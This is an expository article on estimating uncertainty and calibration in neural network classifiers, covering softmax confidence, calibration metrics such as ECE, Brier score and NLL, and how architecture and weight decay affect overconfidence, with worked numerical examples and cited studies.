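# Estimating uncertainty and confidence in neural network predictions

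## What a network's confidence is, and why it can mislead

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training fits to examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually returns a probability with its answer, such as 0.97 that a photograph shows a cat or 0.12 that a scan shows a tumour. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how reliable these probabilities are and how to obtain better ones. It matters whenever someone acts on the probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstacle, and a diagnostic system should pass the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards fail if the network is confident but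 wrong.

### Logits, softmax and the default confidence

For each input, the last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so they depend only on the differences between logits. Because the exponential grows so fast, doubling these differences, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, raises the top probability to 0.87 while leaving the classes in the same order.

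Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over the training examples. An example whose true class gets probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one whose true class gets 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Averaged over the whole population of inputs, the loss is smallest only when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities of the classes, which is a good reason to hope that training will produce accurate probabilities. But training uses a finite set of examples. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies almost all of them correctly, raising its confidence lowers the loss further. The loss can therefore keep falling even when the network's accuracy on new inputs doesn't justify the higher confidence.

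The usual measure of a network's confidence is its largest softmax value, which requires no computation beyond the network's ordinary run. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this measure as the baseline for other methods to beat, but also showed that it can be very misleading if taken at face value. In one test, a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

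### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency: of 100 answers given at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Write ŷ for the predicted class, y for the true one and p̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No practical system meets this condition exactly, and scores such as expected calibration error (ECE) summarise how far a system is from meeting it. The condition also covers only the predicted class. Stricter definitions require the probability of every class to match its frequency, or the whole vector of probabilities to match the class frequencies, and these take more data to check.

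Calibration describes averages, so even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong about individuals. Suppose such a model gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, observe that the group may contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are the same size, the average is still 60%, but the predicted risk is wrong for every patient. They estimated this hidden error, the "grouping loss", and found it in pretrained image and language networks, notably when the test inputs differed from the training data.

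Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on how the confidence values rank, not on their absolute level. The common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher value than a randomly chosen case of the other, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Tested on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor following those estimates would advise even a woman at extreme risk against advanced surgery. Conversely, a classifier with 80% accuracy that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer is perfectly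 calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify its errors.

Softmax confidence often ranks answers well even when its values are too high or too low. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier had a mean confidence of 86% on its wrong answers, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong was still 97%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 66% and 87%. Inaccurate confidence values are easier to fix than a poor ranking, because a correction can adjust them without changing the ranking.

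### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A softmax output of 0.5 for each of two classes looks the same whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The paper illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while more flips would not help predict how the coin will land. Failing to distinguish the two may do no harm if the system has to answer anyway, but it matters if the system can decline to answer or if someone must decide which new examples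 are worth labelling.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. If two classes overlap when the model sees a single measurement of each object, more data of the same kind won't separate them. A second measurement may separate them cleanly, so that what looked like noise becomes something the model can learn, though it usually needs more examples to do so. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that this applies even to the coin, because someone who knew its full physical state could predict the outcome better than chance.

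Researchers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" loosely. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) lists several distinct mathematical quantities that go by each name, and argues that two terms cannot cover everything people want to measure. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, cites a comparison in which aleatoric and epistemic scores performed about equally well, both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among human annotators. The distinction is still useful for thinking about where an error comes from, but a claim that a method outputs one kind or the other needs to be tested on the task at hand.

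### Why confidence can approach 1 far from the data

The best-known criticism of softmax confidence is that it can be high for inputs unlike anything in the training set. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem whose input is a single number and whose training data all lie in one interval. The data determine the network's learned function within that interval, but beyond it the curve continues in the direction it was heading. At a point x* well outside the interval the curve is high, so the squashing function that converts its height to a probability returns 1 for class 1. Many other curves would have fitted the same data but had quite different heights at x*, and a probability computed from the single fitted curve doesn't take them into account.

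Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the sketch into a theorem about networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as that pattern stays fixed, the whole network is one linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a ray. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and the number of regions is finite, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

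In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the top class k and any other class l is therefore

α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l),

which grows without limit as α grows. Softmax depends only on such gaps. With two classes a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, and the limit is exactly 1. The argument needs only that no two classes share the same v in a region, and it then holds for almost every direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, makes the gaps grow more slowly but leaves the limit where it was.

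Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range, so most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But even when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, each ordinary network gave at least 98.7% of it a confidence above 95%. The problem was milder for real but irrelevant pictures. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images.

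The theorem also depends on the architecture. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, breaks the piecewise-linear structure. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss, a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the data. In experiments with small networks fitted to one-dimensional curves, the plain ReLU network continued the local trend beyond the data, while the versions with layer normalisation levelled off. The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture, because the paper also shows that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs. Confidence can also be high when the logit gap is bounded. With two classes,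 a gap that levels off at 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

Another objection is that the one-dimensional picture exaggerates the problem. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 75% to 99% across standard image benchmarks, where chance is 50%. Purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points. The researchers argue that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unrelated image tends to contain few of those features, so it produces weaker last-layer activations, smaller logit gaps and lower confidence. Detection failures were due less to extrapolation than to overlap, where the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same last-layer features as a familiar class. Overlap is therefore probably the larger practical problem for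 ordinary images, while extrapolation matters more for inputs without a natural range, such as raw sensor readings.

### Averaging over many possible networks

The Bayesian alternative keeps the other curves in Gal and Ghahramani's sketch. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights w and uses the training data D to turn it into a posterior, p(w | D), which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights rather than the output of one set: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw. Near the data, plausible networks make similar predictions, so the average stays confident. Far from the data their predictions may differ, which makes the average less confident. Computing the posterior requires dividing by the total probability of the training labels. This is an integral over every possible setting of the weights,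 often in millions of dimensions, and it has no closed form for a neural network. Practical methods therefore approximate the average, for instance by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off (MC dropout).

Even a crude approximation to Bayesian inference changes a network's confidence far from the training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) placed a Gaussian distribution on only the last layer's weights. They proved that, for two classes, confidence along any ray then approaches a limit below 1. The limit depends on the Gaussian's spread, and too wide a spread also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

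The average alone is not enough to identify which kind of uncertainty produced it. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin example, the average probability of heads is one half both when the coin is known to be fair and when every possible bias is equally likely. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how much the individual predictions vary.

### Predicted variances for regression

A network that predicts a quantity, such as the distance to an object, has no softmax and by default returns no confidence at all. A common remedy is a second output for the variance σ² of the error. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, train both outputs with the loss

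(y − f(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x).

A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second, and for a given squared error the loss is smallest when σ² equals that error. The network therefore learns where its errors are large without anyone labelling examples as uncertain. In estimating distance from photographs, a blank wall should get a high variance and a richly textured scene a low one. A known weakness, which *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) describes in reviewing earlier work, is that a network can lower the loss by inflating the variance instead of improving the prediction. That paper's solution is to train the prediction first and add the variance afterwards. A predicted variance also doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty, because far from the training data the variance is itself extrapolated.

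### Questions that decide the choice of method

No single estimate suits every use, and the choice among methods comes down to a handful of practical questions.

- What is the number for? Sending the most doubtful tenth of cases to a person needs only good discrimination. A surgeon who operates whenever the risk of malignancy exceeds 10% needs calibration around 10%. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and the cost of getting it wrong, so two users of the same network may rightly want different measures.
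- Can anyone retrain the network? If not, the options are to correct its outputs, to reuse information from its existing weights and layers, or to train something small on top.
- How many runs per input are affordable? Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey the field and find that cost generally rises with the number of separately trained full networks. They still treat ensembles of such networks as the gold standard, but rate some methods that need a single run as equally strong at detecting unfamiliar inputs.
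- Are there labelled held-out data? Without them nobody can fit a correction such as temperature scaling, or check whether any of the other methods worked.
- How far may the inputs drift from the training data? The standard corrections assume that held-out data and future inputs come from the same distribution. A hospital that buys a new scanner has broken that assumption, possibly without noticing.

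## How to score confidence estimates

Scoring a confidence estimate means comparing it with outcomes on labelled examples not used to train or correct the network. Different scores can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as the following example shows. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions: 50 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 45 are right; 30 with a confidence of 0.80, of which 21 are right; and 20 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 12 are right. In total, 78 are right.

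### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Each point represents a group of predictions with similar confidence, and its coordinates are the group's mean confidence and its share of right answers. For a perfectly calibrated network, every point would lie on the diagonal. The example gives points at (0.95, 0.90), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.60). The first two lie below the diagonal, which means the network is overconfident in those groups. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each group contains, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. Printing the counts or adding error bars solves this.

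The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5.5 percentage points on average. A related score, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in any group, here 0.10. Real networks rarely give exactly the same confidence twice, so predictions are usually grouped by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 10 or 15 intervals of equal width, called bins.

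If we keep the network's answers but replace every confidence with 0.78, the network's overall accuracy, all 100 predictions fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.78, so the ECE is zero. These constant confidences score better than the network's original confidences, although they don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

### NLL and the Brier score

The Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, and both rank the network above the constant forecaster, reversing the ranking by ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. NLL is the cross-entropy from training, averaged over test outcomes. A right answer at confidence c contributes −log c and a wrong one −log(1 − c). Scored only on whether each answer is right, the network has a Brier score of 0.160 and the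 constant forecaster 0.172, while their NLLs are 0.499 and 0.527 (lower is better). With only 100 predictions, though, the Brier gap is about one standard error, and a reliable comparison would need several hundred.

To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose an answer is right with probability q and the system reports c. The expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the best report is c = q. The expected NLL, −q log c − (1 − q) log(1 − c), is also lowest at c = q, where its derivative is zero. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper score. Its expected value is q + c(1 − 2q), which falls as c rises whenever q is above one half. A system scored this way gets its best expected score by reporting 100% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

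The two proper scores, Brier and negative log-likelihood (NLL), differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its Brier score from 0.980 to 0.998, but its NLL from 4.6 to 6.9. If the model gives the true outcome a probability of zero, NLL is infinite. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a few mislabelled test examples can therefore dominate the average NLL. The Brier score is safer on data with doubtful labels, while NLL suits uses where a confident error would be disastrous.

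With more than two classes, both scores usually apply to the whole vector of class probabilities. The Brier score then adds up the squared differences over all classes. Some software divides that sum by the number of classes, so anyone publishing a Brier score should state whether it was divided.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested the constant forecaster on a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They estimated the network's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for each of 40,000 others. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. But NLL rose from 0.65 to 1.45, whereas temperature scaling lowered it to 0.57. Several influential papers report only accuracy and ECE, which together cannot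 reveal this problem. The rise in NLL exaggerates the damage to confidence, because about 1.03 of the 1.45 comes from having to share the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into three parts, which explain why it disagrees with ECE:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Let a be the overall accuracy and w_b be group b's share of the predictions. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the answers are right. Resolution is Σ w_b (acc_b − a)², which grows as the groups' accuracies spread out. Reliability is Σ w_b (conf_b − acc_b)², the squared counterpart of ECE, and lower values are better despite the name.

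For the network, this gives 0.1716 − 0.0156 + 0.0043 = 0.160. The constant forecaster has perfect reliability but no resolution, so its score is just the uncertainty, 0.172. Relabelling the network's 0.95 as 0.90 and its 0.80 as 0.70 would reduce the reliability term to zero and the score to 0.156. No relabelling could lower it further, because changing the groups' numbers doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

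The same reasoning supports comparing correction methods by how much they improve a fixed model's Brier score, as *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) does. A correction that uses only the model's outputs cannot add resolution, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and any loss of resolution counts against the method. In the benchmark's nearly 2,000 experiments, methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

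The split of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is exact only when all the predictions in a group have the same confidence. Lane notes that if every confidence is different, each group contains one case, resolution equals uncertainty, and reliability equals the whole score. For most networks, the three parts therefore depend on the choice of bins, although the Brier score itself does not.

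### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

The AUROC for detecting errors is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The example has 78 × 22 = 1,716 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 933 of them and the two tie in 510, so the AUROC is 0.69. The constant forecaster ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

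The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the least confident answers are dropped. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. The network has a risk of 10% at 50% coverage, 17.5% at 80% and 22% at full coverage. The constant forecaster can only drop answers at random, so its expected risk is 22% at every coverage level. Which point on the curve to use depends on how harmful errors and unanswered cases are.

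AUROC does not measure how many errors a network makes. Two networks can both have an AUROC of 0.69 even if one makes twice as many errors as the other. AUROC is therefore best for comparing confidence measures on the same answers, and the risk-coverage curve is better for comparing whole systems.

| Score | Question it answers | Network | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Do confidence and accuracy agree on average? | 0.055 | 0 |
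| Brier score | How good are the probabilities overall? | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| NLL | The same, with a heavier penalty for confident errors | 0.499 | 0.527 |
| AUROC | Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | How many errors remain if the system answers half the cases? | 10% | 22% |

### How ECE misleads

Chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE averages their absolute values, so they don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated network that made the same 100 predictions as the one in the example, with true success rates of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, would have an average ECE of 0.047. The observed 0.055 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. This check can be run on any test set by replacing each outcome with a random draw at the reported confidence, recomputing ECE, and repeating many times.

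Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the estimate noisier. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect for a perfectly calibrated binary model whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal-width bins and n test cases, the estimated squared calibration error averages about K/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0025, equivalent to a typical gap of 0.05 between predicted probability and observed frequency, even though the model's true gap is zero.

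This bias matters most for well-calibrated models. If a bin has a large real gap, noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it, so the effects largely cancel, but if the real gap is near zero, noise in either direction adds to the total. This probably explains a finding in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated 117,702 image classifiers with between 5 and 500 bins. After temperature scaling, measured ECE roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500. Before scaling, it increased much less. The scaled networks' ranking with 500 bins was also almost unrelated to their ranking with 100.

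Tao and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered less for uncorrected networks, which most of their metrics, including NLL and the Brier score, ranked similarly. So ECE is usually adequate for spotting a badly calibrated network, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two corrections that both work fairly well.

Using too few bins makes ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by 0.10. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to any binned ECE as a precaution. With 15 bins, this adds 0.067, which is often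 more than the ECE itself.

Bin placement also matters. Equal-width bins suit a diagram, but an accurate network gives most of its answers a confidence near 1, so a few bins contain nearly all the data. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions, which makes the estimates more stable but can make a bin very wide where predictions are sparse. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared estimators for binary classifiers in *V-ECE*. They found that 15 equal-mass bins were among the most accurate options, and that some methods were significantly better than 15 equal-width bins.

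The ECE described so far is the top-label version, which uses only the confidence in the predicted class. It can be zero for a network that is overconfident when it predicts "cat" and equally underconfident when it predicts "dog". Classwise error prevents this cancellation. For each class, it compares the class's predicted probability on every test example with how often the class occurs, then averages over the classes. With many classes, however, nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero, and they dominate the result. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, Tao and colleagues found that classwise error with equal-mass bins ranked networks in roughly the opposite order to the other metrics. When one class is especially important, such as a dangerous disease, a separate reliability diagram for that class is more informative than an average over all classes.

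### Estimates without bins, tests and confidence intervals

No estimator can recover the true ECE in every situation. If confidence varies continuously, a test set contains each value at most once. One correct answer at confidence 0.7312 is consistent with a true success rate of 0.73, but also with a rate that jumps between 0 and 1 from one confidence value to the next. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem that for any estimator of squared ECE, there are data distributions on which the estimator's average is far from the true value, however large the test set. Practical methods must therefore assume that accuracy doesn't fluctuate wildly as confidence changes, which is plausible for most networks.

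Under that assumption, several methods avoid bins. Kernel estimators average over nearby confidence values, though *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that they still require choosing how widely to average. Smooth ECE, one such method, sets that width automatically. Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, has no setting to choose. It sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each one's error (outcome minus confidence) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. In a calibrated model, the errors are independent and centred on zero, so the products average to zero. Where the model's confidence is off by r, neighbouring errors share that offset, so the products average about r². Across four pretrained sentiment classifiers, rankECE came closer than binned estimates to a reference value for squared ECE.

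*V-ECE* fits a correction on four-fifths of the test data and measures how much it improves predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth is held out once. On average the estimate is too low rather than too high, because no correction can improve a calibrated model and an imperfect correction captures only part of the error. To test this, Berta and colleagues took the outputs of real classifiers and drew new labels from a known calibration curve. For binary models, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while variants of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. With more classes, V-ECE typically recovered a little over 70% of the true error. For a binary model, it is worth reporting both an ordinary binned ECE and V-ECE, because the true error will often lie between them.

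*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that distance from calibration, a popular alternative to ECE, can be low even when a model's predictions lead to bad decisions. This metric is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a model predicts 0.74 whenever it is going to happen and 0.76 whenever it isn't. Moving every prediction by 0.01, to 0.75, would make the model calibrated, so its distance is tiny. But anyone who acts on predictions of 0.75 or more gets every case wrong, and the true ECE is 0.385. The paper proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which is the largest gap between the average prediction and the event's frequency over any interval of predicted probabilities, weighted by how often predictions fall in that interval. Finite data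 are enough to estimate it, and a low value guarantees that no adjustment that preserves the order of the predictions would lead to much better yes-or-no decisions.

Statistical tests address the narrower question of whether a model is calibrated at all. Spiegelhalter's z statistic, one of the 82 metrics in Lane's review, is

z = Σ(y − c)(1 − 2c) / √(Σ(1 − 2c)² c(1 − c)),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a calibrated model, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In the example it is 2.07, just beyond the usual 5% threshold, even though the ECE was barely above its chance level. The difference arises because both of the network's gaps are in the direction of overconfidence, and ECE throws the direction away. A test doesn't measure how serious the problem is, however, and with enough data it will reject almost any real model.

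A confidence interval for the expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how large the miscalibration is. It is commonly computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the test set many times and recomputes ECE. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. Their alternative subtracts the bias from squared ECE and accounts for how differently the estimate behaves when the true error is zero. If the interval includes zero, the test data cannot distinguish the model from a calibrated one.

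### A minimal reporting standard

A paper or product evaluation that makes a claim about confidence should include at least the following.

- Accuracy, the number of test examples, and confirmation that none of them served to fit a correction.
- NLL or the Brier score on the full class probabilities, with the convention for the Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always putting a proper score next to ECE. If there was a correction, give the values before and after it.
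- A reliability diagram with the number of predictions in each bin.
- ECE, with the number and type of bins and whether it is top-label or classwise. Tao and colleagues advise repeating it with several bin counts after a correction, and a ranking of methods that changes with the bin count is not a result.
- AUROC for detecting errors, or the error rate at the levels of coverage the system would actually use.
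- A measure of uncertainty for each score. NLL and the Brier score are plain averages over test cases, so an ordinary standard error will do. ECE needs a purpose-built interval, or at least the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same test set.

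## How depth, width, weight decay and normalisation affect confidence

Two networks with the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration, and some of the difference comes from their design and training. This section covers depth (the number of layers), width (the number of units or filters in each layer), weight decay (a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training) and normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network). In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100. The average confidence of LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, a newer design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy. The two networks differ in almost every respect, so the researchers then varied one factor at a time.

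### The 2017 experiments

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested the effect of depth by training ResNets on CIFAR-100 with 64 filters in every layer and changing only the number of layers. To test width, it fixed the depth at 14 layers and changed the number of filters. In both cases, expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially as the networks got larger, even where classification error fell. The smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated.

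The third factor was batch normalisation. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the unit's values over the current batch of training examples and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Adding batch normalisation to a 6-layer convolutional network raised accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates.

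Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 after each training step. The researchers varied its strength in a 110-layer ResNet whose only other regularisation was batch normalisation and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Accuracy peaked at a moderate strength, but ECE kept falling well beyond that point. It rose a little at the strongest setting, possibly because so much decay interfered with training. A decay rate chosen for accuracy was therefore too weak for the best calibration. The top ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much decay as their predecessors.

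Guo and colleagues found that, in a few convolutional networks of the time, calibration worsened with greater depth, greater width and batch normalisation, and improved with weight decay. They state that they "cannot claim causality". A deeper network also fits its training data more closely and may need a different learning rate, and any of these differences could account for a change in ECE.

### How training inflates the logits

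The proposed explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, let the margin m be the true class's logit minus the other one. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−m)). A margin of 4 gives the true class a probability of 0.982 and a loss of 0.018. Doubling the margin to 8 doesn't change the predicted class, but it cuts the loss to 0.0003. Once every training example has a positive margin, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 always lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite scale.

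The same growth is harmful on test data because some margins are negative. A wrong answer has a loss of 4.0 at a margin of −4 and 8.0 at −8. Suppose a network gets 5% of test cases wrong and every margin is 4 or −4. Its average NLL is 0.22. If further training doubles all the margins and corrects a fifth of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 4% but the NLL rises to 0.32.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test error and negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped at that point. NLL then got worse for the rest of training, while test error improved from 29% to 27%. The researchers suggested that larger networks are more overconfident because they can push the training loss lower.

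In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured NLL separately on correctly classified and misclassified test images. After they cut the learning rate after epoch 150, the average NLL of the correctly classified images continued to fall. Overall test NLL rose only because of the misclassified images, on which the network grew steadily more confident. ECE rose at the same time. Stopping training at the epoch with the best validation ECE improved calibration but gave significantly higher test error.

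*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the training classes, the length of its weight vector grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of training time. The validation loss also grows if the boundary that training is approaching misclassifies even one validation example. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that in three deep architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the size of the weights rose throughout training without weight decay, but did not rise steadily with weight decay.

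A model can be overconfident without having large capacity. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, a network with a single layer and two classes. Their data followed a logistic model, and there were many more examples n than parameters d. Even so, without regularisation, the fitted model was overconfident at every confidence level above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. They attribute this to two errors in the fitted weight vector. If the vector is too long, all the logits are too large in magnitude, and if it points in a slightly wrong direction, the true odds are less extreme than the fitted ones.

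The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and lets n and d grow together. With d fixed and n growing, classical theory predicts errors in either direction about equally often. The result suggests that calibration depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, which would help explain why the same network can be well calibrated on one dataset and badly calibrated on another.

### How weight decay limits the scale and normalisation weakens the limit

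Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The penalty creates a finite minimum. Take a model with a single adjustable scale s, in which every training example has a margin of s, and minimise

log(1 + exp(−s)) + (λ/2) s².

With λ = 0.01, the best s is about 3.4, which gives a confidence of 0.966. Reducing the penalty to λ = 0.001 raises the best s to 5.2 and the confidence to 0.995. In a deep ReLU network without normalisation or bias terms, the effect multiplies across layers, so shrinking the weights of each of ten layers by 1% shrinks the logits by almost 10%.

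Weight decay cannot hold down the logits by shrinking weights that feed into batch normalisation. If all the weights feeding a normalised unit double, the unit's mean and standard deviation double too, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) notes that rescaling those weights has almost no effect on the normalised output, and would have none without the small constant that software adds to prevent division by zero.

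In batch-normalised networks, weight decay affects training through the learning rate. When the weight vector w doubles in length, the gradient halves and a step of a given size turns the vector by half the angle, so its direction changes a quarter as fast. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) expresses this as an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal rate. Without decay, the weights grow and learning slows. In one experiment in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), this growth cut the effective rate to a tenth over the first 50 epochs, whereas with decay the rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes. The paper attributes nearly all of weight decay's accuracy benefit in these networks to this effect.

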